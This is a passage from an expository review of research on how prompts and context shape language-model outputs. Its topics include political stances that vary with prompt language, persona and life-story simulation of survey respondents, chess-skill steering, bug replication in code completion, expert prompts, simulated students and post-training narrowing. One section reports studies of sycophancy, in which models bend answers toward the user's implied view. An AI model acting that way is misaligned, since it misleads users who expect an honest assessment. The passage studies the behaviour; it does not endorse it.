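- **The translations.** Durmus's team had the model translate the questions and native speakers check them. Liu's team used the survey's own translations.

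No experiment has varied these one at a time. It is also unclear what the percentages in the later study represent. When a prompt asks in Chinese what share of people agree, the model may estimate the share among Chinese people. The language of the prompt would then affect which population the model estimates without changing the view it would express itself.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking models to take sides. Seven of their 24 issues were disputes between countries with different languages, and they asked seven models about each one in both languages. The model switched sides between languages in 36.7% of cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 is more favourable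 to the Chinese government in Chinese. DeepSeek's model, however, supported the Chinese government on Tibet and the South China Sea whatever the prompt.

Some of these reversals may be chance. Alali and colleagues used three wordings per language, sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and took the majority answer. On Kashmir, most models changed sides between wordings even in English. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* by testing seven post-trained models in 14 languages with 11 wordings of the instruction. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that scores people on an economic and a social scale. Every model's position differed significantly between languages. On the social scale, the larger Aya Expanse model's position differed between 53 of the 91 pairs of languages, and the smallest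 Qwen model's between 16. However, they did not compare the answers in Turkish with the opinions of Turks, so the study does not show that using a language moves a model towards the views of its speakers.

Together, these studies indicate that the language of a prompt affects a model's answers. It can reverse an answer about a territorial dispute, where each country's press largely backs its own side, but the measured shifts on general questions about values are slight.

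### Life stories

A label such as "a Republican aged 45" leaves most of a person open. *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a way to fill in the rest. *User Simulation via Language Models* calls the method Anthology, and it works in four steps:

1. The researchers ask a base model something open-ended, such as "Tell me about yourself", and keep the life story it writes.
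2. They put multiple-choice questions to the model to find the age, party and other traits of the story's narrator.
3. They match each real survey participant with the narrator whose traits are closest.
4. They place the story before the survey question and record the model's answer.

With these stories, base models came closer to the answers of Pew's American Trends Panel than with earlier kinds of persona prompt, and the improvement extended to under-represented groups. Later versions lengthen the stories. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses questions from the American Voices Project, which collected Americans' life histories, to interview a base model. The dissertation adds a second, post-trained model that rejects answers inconsistent with the story so far.

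A story may work better than a label because it resembles what people write about themselves. An instruction to pretend to be a Republican, or a question about what Russians think, looks more like text about a group, and outsiders write much of that text. Using many different stories can also produce varied answers, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A hundred stories about people of the same age and party can produce a 60 to 40 split, while a hundred copies of one description would all get the same answer from such a model.

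The same kind of model writes the stories, so they can't add people who are missing from the corpus. The dissertation attributes much of the reported failure of simulated respondents to the use of assistants instead of base models. That claim depends on matched comparisons of the two.

A backstory's details may also fail to affect the answers. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared what people and simulated participants said in their own words about changing their behaviour, for example by exercising more. Most of the people mentioned retirement, but the model never did, although it was easy to infer from the ages and illnesses in the backstories. The model's answers were consistent with the backstories but left out consequences that a person in that situation would mention unprompted. The study concluded that models were not yet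 faithful enough to stand in for participants, but it dates from 2023 and would be worth repeating with the longer stories.

### Learned opinion or stereotype

A model can move towards a group's answers because it has learned how the group divides, or because it has learned a caricature of the group. In this invented example, two groups answer questions about two policies:

| | Policy 1: support in groups A and B | Policy 2: support in groups A and B |
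|---|---|---|
| Real people, and a model that has learned their views | 70% and 40% | 55% and 55% |
| A model with a stereotype | 97% and 5% | 90% and 15% |

On policy 1, the stereotype matches each group's majority view, so checking only which side each group is on can't distinguish the two models. They differ in how much disagreement they show within each group and in their results on policy 2, where group membership does not predict the answer.

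One example from Durmus and colleagues fails both tests. About 31% of both Americans and Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. Without a named country, the model chose this answer 0.8% of the time. Asked how someone from Russia would answer, it chose it 73.9% of the time, and it chose "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% of Russians. Naming Russia thus moved the model from 30 points below the Russian figure for "morally unacceptable" to 43 points above it. The model explained that most Russians would disapprove, citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Durmus and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such overshooting is. On average, naming a country brought the model's answers closer to that country's.

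Other work suggests that it isn't rare. Text-davinci-003, one of the post-trained models that Santurkar's team tested, typically gave over 99% of the probability to a single option. Its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates more than the full range of their views. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that simulated respondents could match a population's average answers while varying much less than real people. Nearly half of the statistical relationships between people's traits and their answers also differed significantly from the human data, and in a third of cases the relationship had the wrong sign.

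Neruda and colleagues tried to reconstruct the Czech parliamentary election of 2021. They described 3,880 survey respondents to four OpenAI models, in Czech, using ten facts about each, such as age, education, region, income and interest in politics. For each respondent i, a model gave a probability of voting and a probability for each party p. The predicted share of party p is then

V(p) = Σ_i P(i votes) · P(i chooses p) / Σ_i P(i votes)

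For the best models, these shares differed from the official results by about 2.5 percentage points on average, comparable to the last polls before the election. But the models' training text extended to 2023 or 2024, so it contained the result. When asked for the result directly, GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points. The accuracy of the national totals is therefore poor evidence that the models have learned how different kinds of people vote.

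The differences between respondents are more informative. When GPT-4o gave a respondent a high probability of voting for one of the two centrist and centre-right coalitions, it also tended to give them a high probability of voting for the other (a correlation of 0.76) and a low probability of voting for the populist party ANO (−0.81 with one of the coalitions). Municipal results show the same blocs, and surveys of how voters switched parties are consistent with them. The national result alone does not contain this pattern, but commentary on Czech politics does, and a model that exaggerated the differences between old and young voters would also reproduce it.

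Testing a model on events that happened after its training text ends rules out recall. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), Kozlowski and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 whose training text ended in October 2019 about COVID-19 policies, and it reproduced the differences between the US parties in 84% of cases. The model must have generalised from what the parties' supporters had said about other subjects. But a stereotype can generalise too, since anyone who believes that Republicans dislike government mandates could have guessed their attitude to masks.

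Policy 2 in the table is the harder test, and few studies attempt it. Neruda and colleagues call elections an easy case because journalists constantly explain in print who votes for whom. Even among Czech parties, demographic traits predict support for ANO less well than political cynicism does. Neruda and colleagues suggest testing models on trust in institutions and belief in conspiracy theories, which their survey also covers but the press discusses less. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) report in *MILLSTONE* that Khan and colleagues have shown that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues does not predict its agreement on others. One would expect this if the model had learned only the better-known part of the culture's opinions.

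The best evidence against pure stereotyping comes from questions about the other side. People tend to exaggerate their political opponents' views, so Democrats describe Republicans differently from how Republicans describe themselves. A model with a single stereotype of Republicans would describe them in much the same way whether it answered as a Democrat or a Republican. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) used longer and more consistent life stories to test for such misperceptions. The Berkeley dissertation reports that base models given these stories reproduced the misperceptions, along with differences between the parties in moral judgement. However, these questions are still about party, a subject the training text covers extensively.

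### The user's opinion and arguments in the prompt

People often reveal their own view when they ask a question, and a model's tendency to agree with that view is called sycophancy. Triedman and Shmatikov recount experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which even an implicit judgement in the prompt strongly biased a model's response towards that judgement, for example when the user asked for feedback on a piece of writing. Replies in ordinary text may often come from people who share the first writer's views, so a model could learn some of this agreement just by predicting text. Post-training can also reward agreement, and experiments on assistants don't separate the two causes.

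Milder hints have less effect on strongly held positions. Alali and colleagues reversed their questions, asking for instance whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified" in starting its military campaign against Ukraine. A model that agreed with whichever wording it was given would switch sides. They tested nine models on 24 issues, and the model switched sides in 27 of the 216 combinations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model never switched, and Mistral's small model switched on eight issues.

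Triedman and Shmatikov kept the question neutral and varied the arguments presented alongside it. They took 107 debates and about a thousand human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, on subjects from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Each prompt included no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side. They randomised the order of the arguments, used six wordings and repeated each prompt 15 times. They tested five models on all the debates and four others on the ten most divisive.

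Arguments in the prompt could move a model from one extreme to the other. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when the prompt contained only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when the prompt contained only arguments against. When the arguments were three to one for removal, it favoured removal 93.3% of the time, but when they were three to one against, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time.

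A single argument sometimes outweighed several on the other side. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour appeared among several against, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single contrary argument shifted their answers by more than 50 points. A model that gave each argument equal weight would not shift this much. Perhaps these models already leaned towards the lone argument's side, and one argument was enough to make them express that view.

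The models' scores range only from 5.2 to 7.1 out of 100 for the full set of debates, though Triedman and Shmatikov describe all of them as open-minded. These scores look worse than they are because a model could reach 100 only by abandoning its original position even when the arguments supported it. By their formula, a model that starts wholly on one side and switches completely whenever most of the arguments oppose it would score 33. The actual scores are still well below that, so on many issues the arguments did not overturn the original position. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before seeing any arguments. Arguments occasionally backfired, as when one-sided arguments against a ban on TikTok made the smaller Llama model 12.2% more favourable to the ban.

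Arguments also affected whether a model took a position. Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but it stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Alali and colleagues found that balanced arguments could also change a model's stance. A brief argument against the model's position did so in 45 of 216 cases, and a pair of arguments, one for each side, did so in 37. If only the direction of the arguments mattered, the balanced pair should have had much less effect. Part of the effect probably came from the new wording, since the prompts with arguments often rephrased the question and listed the two sides as options.

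### Problems with questionnaires

Most of these results come from survey questions, and a model's answer to a survey question can depend on features unrelated to opinion. The simplest is the order of the options. Suppose a model would agree with a statement 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) if order had no effect, but listing an option first doubles its odds. With "agree" first, the odds of agreeing are 3 and the model agrees 75% of the time. With "agree" second, they are 0.75 and it agrees 43% of the time. Averaging the two results gives 59%, close to the original 60%.

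Santurkar's team repeated their analysis with shuffled answer options and different prompt templates, and their conclusions held. Liu's team also shuffled the options and found that each model's country scores correlated at 0.97 or more with the originals. These correlations suggest that option order has little effect on which countries a model resembles most, but they are weaker evidence about any single answer, because changes on individual questions can cancel out in an average over 144 of them.

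A second problem is forced choice. The Political Compass has no neutral option, and many researchers add an instruction to pick one answer. In Alali's study, o3-mini was the only model to stay neutral on Kashmir when asked directly, but it took a side under all four other kinds of prompt. Röttger and colleagues compared question formats for GPT-3.5 and an early Mistral model. According to Gurgurov and colleagues' summary of the results, multiple-choice questions often produced neutral answers or refusals, while open questions produced more definite, right-wing and libertarian views. A model's apparent politics can therefore depend on the question format. Refusals also distort the results. If a model refuses five times out of six, a percentage based on its remaining answers describes only a sixth of its responses.

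Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. In Alali's study, every model changed its stance on at least one issue between three versions of the same direct question, and Mistral did so on 11 of the 24 issues. Khan and colleagues conclude from similar instability that a model's apparent culture may be an artefact of the study's design. By contrast, Moore and colleagues found that large models, with 34 billion parameters or more, made consistent value judgements across paraphrases, question types and languages, sometimes more consistent than people's. (Triedman and Shmatikov summarise both studies.) The choice of questions may account for some of the disagreement. Alali's team picked disputes on which countries take opposite sides, and a model's answers are more likely to vary on those than on widely shared values.

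Some researchers have responded by asking each question in many forms and averaging the answers, as Ceron's team did. The average is more stable than a single answer, but it describes a mix of prompts that the researchers chose and that users may never type, which matters if the answer depends on the wording. Others have dropped the questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues later built 2.49 million prompts from issues and requests in real chatbot conversations and examined eight models' replies. This method is closer to ordinary use, but it still needs a second model to classify the replies. Alali's team checked 60 such classifications by hand and found only two mistakes.

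Neither method eliminates the effect of wording. If a prompt is evidence about its writer, some effect should remain, because different people phrase the same question differently. It is more useful to check whether a cue changes answers more than a rewording that ought to be harmless. In Gurgurov's comparison, changing the language did have a larger effect than such rewording for the larger models. For the seven models that Alali's team tested in other languages, changing the language altered the stance in 30 of 126 cases (24%), while an opposing argument did so in 16% and reversing the question in 9%. The language figure is somewhat inflated because, for the seven disputes between countries, a change in either language counted.

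## How prompts and context select among levels of skill

The wording of a question can reveal how much its writer knows, as well as what they believe. A text full of spelling mistakes and muddled arithmetic will probably continue with more of both, so a model that predicts it accurately should make similar mistakes when continuing it.

In a hypothetical chess position, strong players choose the best move 80% of the time and weak players 30% of the time. In games between weak players, a model that gives the best move a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, counting all the other moves as one alternative. A model that always predicts strong play gives the best move a probability of 0.8, and its average loss in the same games is 1.19. Next-token training on these games therefore favours the first model, even though it plays worse.

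A model's performance in one context can thus fall well short of what it has learned. A model that can predict a grandmaster's moves accurately may still play badly if the moves so far look like a beginner's. But no prompt can bring out a skill that the model never acquired.

### Player ratings in a chess model

The clearest evidence comes from chess, where every player has a numerical rating. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models saw each game as a string of characters recording the moves, without the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, scored about 70% (counting a draw as half a win) against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, rated around 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from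 all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not reciting them.

Karvonen then trained a probe to tell from the model's activations whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on a network with random parameters, so some of the accuracy comes from the moves themselves, not from anything the model learned. The 21-point difference suggests that training on moves alone led the model to estimate skill.

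To find out whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen steered the model with the difference between its average activations in 2,000 games by high-rated players and in 2,000 by low-rated players. Adding this skill direction should make the model play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The models played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition, some from the normal starting position and some after 20 random moves:

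| Model and starting position | No change | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The random moves cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the skill direction then raised it to 43.2%. A model that predicts moves should play badly after such an opening, because blunders are evidence of a weak player. If weak players blunder on 10% of their moves and strong players on 2%, each blunder multiplies the odds that a player is weak by five, and each sound move multiplies them by 0.92. Four blunders in a player's first ten moves therefore multiply the odds by about 375. Random moves contain many blunders, and the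 probe labeled 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe had learned from human games and could choose only between two labels, neither of which fits random moves. The intervention is more convincing, because Karvonen took the direction from ordinary games and it still recovered half of the lost score. The other half may not have been recovered because the positions were unfamiliar, or because the direction captures only part of the model's estimate of skill.

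Adding the direction gained only a few points in games from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that the players in the training text, whose average rating was 1690, were already better than the model, so it had little unused skill to bring out. The steep falls after subtracting the direction are less informative than the gains, because many ways of disturbing a network would make it play worse. But the model wasn't simply broken, since over 98% of its moves were still legal.

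The probes predict the positions of the pieces most accurately from the middle and later layers of the network, and the player's skill most accurately from the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model works out the position and some candidate moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate then affects which candidate it picks.

Other chess models receive the rating directly. Maia (2020) uses separate networks for different rating ranges, and Maia-2 (2024) is a single network that takes the rating as an input. In *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), the user states the rating in ordinary language. Siu and Istead kept a strong existing chess network fixed and trained additional parts to predict human moves by adjusting the network's choice of move according to a written description of the game. A prompt that names a low rating should therefore produce a low-rated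 player's mistakes. The network's choices varied continuously with the rating in the prompt.

UniMaia shows that a strong system can play at many lower levels on request if its training has connected descriptions of players with the moves such players make. It doesn't show that a language model infers skill from text, because the prompt states the skill level and the underlying network is not a language model.

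### Bugs in unfinished code

Programming resembles chess in that a mistake early in a text may indicate a weak writer. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models a description of a programming task and the beginning of a solution. In one set of tasks, they reversed a single operator in this beginning, for example by changing a plus to a minus. In another, they used the beginnings of incorrect solutions that people had submitted to coding contests. The table shows how often the finished program passed its tests when CodeGen, a model with 2 billion parameters, completed it:

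| What the model received | Reversed operator | Contest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Description and a correct beginning | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Description, with the half-written solution removed | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Description and a beginning with a bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |

A bug in the prompt can make the finished program fail without turning the model into a bad programmer. Dinh and colleagues kept only bugs that make the program fail when the original, correct ending follows them. The model could add to the code but not change it, so a competent continuation that overlooked the bug would fail every time.

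This seems to be what usually happened. Dinh and colleagues inspected CodeGen's failures and found that in 90% of cases its usual completions were the same as they would have been without the bug. A model that had lowered its estimate of the programmer's skill should have written something different. One reversed operator is also only weak evidence of incompetence, because good programmers make slips too.

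Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, looked at errors that appear in the new code itself. They took 100,000 unfinished functions from public Python projects, sampled ten completions of each from CodeGen, and ran a program that detects certain errors without executing the code. They then compared the error rates for contexts that already contained an error of the same type with those for contexts that did not. The right-hand column follows from the other two:

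| Type of error | Rate if the context has this error | Times as high as without it | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name used but never defined | 26.3% | 7.8 | 3.4% |
| Variable defined but never used | 14.1% | 8.5 | 1.7% |
| Text template with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 215.5 | 0.1% |

These are correlations in real projects, so the existing error need not have caused the new one. A file may call a function whose definition is missing, and any sensible completion might call it again. Programmers probably repeat their own errors too. Someone who writes a text template with nothing to fill in may not know that it's pointless and so may write another. The right test compares the model's completion with the function the programmer actually wrote next. If people also repeat the error 20% of the time, a model that repeats it at that rate is predicting accurately.

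Errors in the context also account for only a minority of new errors. Of the completions with an undefined name, 26% followed a context that already had one.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from well-known Java projects, using prompts that stopped just before each bug. The study compared the line each model wrote next with both the faulty original and the later correction. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, reproduced the correction exactly in 27.7% of cases and the bug exactly in 27.8%. Across all seven models, lines closer to the correction were about as common as lines closer to the bug (151 and 149 per model).

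Across all seven models, about 40% of the lines closer to the bug were identical to it, slightly less than the 44% in the paper's abstract. Guo and colleagues attribute these exact copies to memorisation, since public code collections contain these projects both before and after the repair. If so, their results are another case of a corpus that contradicts itself. However, memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the team reports similar patterns for bugs from 2021 to 2023 that were less likely to be in the training text. Models may also write the bug for the same reason the programmer did, since it is often a natural thing to write at that point.

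The study also concludes that bug-prone code is much harder for models than normal code. GPT-4, for instance, gave exactly the right line in 12.3% of cases, against 29.9% for comparable lines without a known bug. But the share of its lines that didn't resemble anything a programmer had written there was about the same for both kinds of code, 40% and 39%. GPT-4 therefore came close to a programmer's line about equally often in both, although in bug-prone code that line could be either the buggy version or the corrected one.

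All these models date from 2022 to 2024. Their error rates are a poor guide to current coding assistants, which can often correct a faulty line instead of only continuing after it.

### A weak programmer or a repeated pattern

A model that makes more errors when its context already contains one may have inferred that the programmer is weak, or it may be repeating a pattern from the context, as it would repeat an unusual variable name. Ding and colleagues suggest that the errors are an unwanted effect of learning from examples in the prompt, which is closer to the second explanation. Their figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they count only new errors of the same type as the old one.

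The explanations make different predictions about other types of error. In this invented example, a researcher plants an undefined name in a function that the rest of the program never uses, then has the model write a separate function:

| | Undefined names in the new function | Loops that stop one step early |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 3% | 2% |
| Planted error, if the model copies patterns | 25% | 2% |
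| Planted error, if the model infers a weak programmer | 8% | 5% |

The planted error is in unused code, so it can't make the new function fail. This avoids the problem with the experiment by Dinh and colleagues. The researcher should also plant code that is unusual but correct, to check whether anything odd in the context disrupts the model. Data from human programmers would show how large the effect should be. If people who leave names undefined also get their loops wrong two and a half times as often as others, a good predictor should produce the 5% in the last row.

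A model may both estimate skill and copy from its context. Removing or reversing a skill direction, as Karvonen did for chess, would help separate the two, because it should reduce the errors that come from the skill estimate and leave most of the copying. The chess result is hard to explain as copying. The skill direction improved play after a random opening, even though it came from games without random moves and so contains no instruction to stop making them.

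### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many guides to chatbots recommend opening with a line such as "You are an expert in mathematics", but such lines may not raise a model's skill, even though context can lower it. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on nine post-trained open models, using 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions in 26 subjects. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and most of the others were relationships such as mother or friend. No role did significantly better than the question alone, and some did worse. Roles that suited the subject of the question did slightly better than others.

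Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the answers improved accuracy a lot, but this doesn't show that each question has a role that helps the model answer it, because a model that is unsure of an answer will get it right under some of 162 prompts by luck. Automatic methods for choosing the role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test, with nine post-trained models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert prompts improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. In the best case, describing an expert in the relevant branch of a subject significantly improved Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on 37% of the tasks and harmed it on none. Very narrow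 expert descriptions harmed Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on 22% of the tasks and improved it on half as many.

The gains were largest when another model wrote a new expert description for each question. A description such as "an expert in the properties of the ceiling function" (which rounds numbers up) also indicates which mathematics the question requires, so the model may have benefited from that hint rather than from the claim to expertise. A fair control would mention the same topic without mentioning an expert.

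Details that should make no difference sometimes had larger effects than expertise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models irrelevant details, such as that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green. These prompts significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The measure takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical name or colour. But a drop of almost 30 points is too large to be just the worst of twelve small random variations, and irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average.

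If models treat a prompt as evidence about its writer, mentioning a favourite colour should hardly affect how they answer an algebra problem. The effect varies so much between tasks that it looks more like a fault in how the models handle prompts than an inference about skill, such as guessing that someone who announces a favourite colour is probably a child. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the largest ones, with at least 70 billion parameters.

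### Simulating weak students

Some users instead need a model that makes the mistakes of a particular kind of learner. Trainee teachers can practise on a simulated pupil, and exam boards would like to know how hard a new question is without first trying it on hundreds of students.

A model simulating a student needs to reproduce the student's particular mistakes, not just a lower score. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will say that 52 − 27 is 35, but will correctly say that 58 − 27 is 31, because the mistake has no effect there. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulated student should apply a misconception consistently wherever it is relevant and perform at the assigned level elsewhere. They describe a "competence paradox", in which developers train a model to be broadly capable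 and then ask it to be partly ignorant. In their view, a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a novice.

The chess models are a reason to doubt that this is inevitable. UniMaia's underlying network retains everything it learned about chess and still plays like a weaker human on request. A system that has learned the right answer can still give a typical wrong one if its training rewarded it for doing so.

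Assistants, however, have difficulty estimating how hard students find a question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on questions from a US medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, a US college admission test. The models estimated each question's difficulty, either with no role or in the role of a weak, average or strong student, and their rankings were compared with the difficulty for real students. Without a role, the correlation between the estimated and real rankings averaged 0.28. GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than its predecessor GPT-4.1 (0.44), although GPT-5 is better at solving problems.

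Individual student roles changed the correlation inconsistently. Averaging the estimates from all the roles raised it to 0.35. This doesn't show that the models simulated students well, because averaging several noisy estimates usually improves accuracy anyway. When the models answered the questions themselves, they often had no trouble with ones that students find hard, and prompting them to act as a weak student did little to change this. The prompts included little about what a weak student would know, because Li and colleagues wanted to test the models' own idea of such a student.

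More detailed instructions do not solve the problem. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied pupils simulated by GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, each with a written profile of what the pupil knew, misunderstood and could work out. Human teachers had talked with the simulated pupils about addition, subtraction or, in the science lesson, an unknown substance. In 130 conversations, most violations of the profile in the subtraction and science lessons made the pupil too competent. The most common kind was using knowledge or a method that the pupil was not supposed to have, which made up 67% of the violations in subtraction, 55% in science and 37% in addition. Less often, the simulated pupil noticed the misconception or learned from the teacher when the profile ruled this out.

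Xu and colleagues selected these conversations because each contained a violation, so the percentages do not show how often simulated pupils slip. To see whether the slips would recur, the team took cases of excess competence in subtraction and science and put the teacher's last question to five model configurations in several ways. These are the rates for GPT-5.3, which had produced the original slips:

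| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The conversation so far, in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The conversation replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new version of the conversation, with the model's own earlier replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that single-question tests may be insufficient. Their comparison is somewhat biased against the longer conversations, because they chose cases in which this model had already failed in that context. Any change to the context would probably have reduced the failures somewhat. But most of the other configurations, which had not produced the original failures, showed the same pattern.

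The theory of inferred writers suggests another reason conversations might make the problem worse. If a simulated pupil explains a step too well early on, the transcript becomes evidence that the pupil understands subtraction, regardless of the profile. Consistent with this, rates were lower when the model generated its own earlier replies than when it continued the original transcript, but the new conversations also differed in other ways. An experiment could test this explanation by removing one overly competent reply from a transcript and leaving the rest unchanged.

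More capable models generally kept to the profile better, but extra reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.5 departed from the profile slightly less often on isolated questions but more often in conversations.

### Why both requests may fail after post-training

Post-training could explain why expert prompts add so little skill and novice prompts remove so little. If developers reward correct answers whatever the prompt, they strengthen the assistant persona, a competent default character, and the prompt's wording has less influence.

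In this invented example, a competent writer answers 90% of questions correctly and a weak one 40%. The odds in favour of the competent writer start at 1 to 1 in the base model and 99 to 1 in the post-trained model. An expert prompt multiplies these odds by ten, and a novice prompt divides them by ten.

| | Novice prompt | No role | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.5% | 65.0% | 85.5% |
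| Post-trained model | 85.4% | 89.5% | 89.9% |

The same evidence moves the base model by 20 points in either direction. It moves the post-trained model up by less than half a point, because that model already puts almost all the weight on the competent writer, and down by only 4 points, because the prompt is too weak to overcome the starting odds. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found effects of this size when they tested roles for levels of education. Each step up, from "uneducated" through primary school to graduate, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. People with those levels of education would differ far more on questions about physics or law.

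If this account is right, enough evidence should eventually get the model to imitate a novice convincingly. For instance, twenty worked examples of a pupil's errors should work even if a one-line instruction doesn't. But post-training may instead have changed how the model writes as a novice, by rewarding correct answers even in that role. More examples would then help much less. Or the corpus may contain too few records of children's mistakes for the model to have learned what they look like, in which case the base model would fail too.

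The studies of expert prompts and simulated students can't distinguish these possibilities, because they tested assistants without their base models. An experiment could give a base model and its post-trained version the same pupil profile and a growing number of examples. This would show whether post-training weakens the selection of skill and whether more examples can restore it.

### Combining the skills of different writers

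A prompt can select a level of skill without making the model imitate one person. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outperform every writer in its training text: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation.

Skill selection relies on writers who are good at different things, while denoising is the majority vote that a low temperature produces when writers make different mistakes. In the earlier example of three experts, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 was right only 40% of the time, like each expert, because all three wrote equally about every subject. But experts tend to write about what they know. If each subject's expert writes 80% of the text about it, and the other two, who guess correctly 10% of the time, write the rest, the model is right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on every subject. It now beats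 all three experts at the same temperature, because the topic of the question is a clue to who is likely to be writing.

The topic of a question can select a level of skill without an expert prompt. Questions about contract law occur mostly in text by people who know some law, which may be another reason why adding "You are a lawyer" helps so little. Where amateurs outnumber specialists, as they may on nutrition or investing, the topic selects for amateur writing instead.

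Skill generalisation goes further, because the model answers questions that no single writer in the corpus could have answered. One writer might know which company made an engine, while another knows where that company had its factory. A model that has learned from both could work out where the engine was made.

Abreu and colleagues studied these effects with a knowledge graph, a network in which each link records a fact about two things. They simulated experts who each generated training text from their own area of expertise, so they could check whether the model outperformed all of its sources. They found that several kinds of diversity in the training data helped it do so.

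Their experiment shows what can happen in an artificial world with clean facts, but it does not estimate how much each of the three effects contributes to a commercial model's skill. The picture of a model choosing among writers is least adequate for generalisation. The model can answer the engine question only by combining what two people wrote, so making either of them more likely as the author would not be enough.

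## How post-training narrows the range of views

A base model that has learned from many writers can give many answers to the same question. After post-training, it usually gives fewer. Developers want part of this change because it removes wrong and abusive answers, but variety also disappears on questions where people reasonably disagree. One proposed cause is that the people who rate responses prefer familiar text. Another is that post-training selects one kind of character from the many in the training text.

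### Book reviews and computer programs

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, gave the effect its name. A model shows generative monoculture if its outputs vary less in some attribute than the human text it learned from:

Dispersion of h(x) in the model's text < Dispersion of h(x) in the source text

Here h extracts an attribute from a text x, such as the sentiment of a review or the algorithm in a program, and dispersion is any measure of spread, such as entropy. The definition applies to one attribute at a time, so a set of reviews can cover many topics and still be narrow in sentiment.

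To represent the source text, Wu and colleagues took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books. These reviews were probably in the models' training text, though the companies don't confirm it. Five models then reviewed the same books. Each book's average sentiment ranged from 0 to 1 in the human reviews, but in those by the chat version of Llama 2 it was above 0.85 for most books, including some that readers had disliked.

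Post-training shifts the views a model expresses as well as narrowing their range. If 30% of readers liked a book, a model that matched frequencies would write three favourable reviews out of ten. A model that exaggerated the majority view would write fewer, yet Llama 2 wrote mostly favourable ones.

GPT-4's correct solutions to a coding problem used a narrower range of algorithms than people's solutions did, but the models' programs were more often correct and efficient. Wu and colleagues suspect that post-training on human preferences caused the results for both programs and reviews, and that a preference for positive text carried over to reviews that didn't need to be positive.

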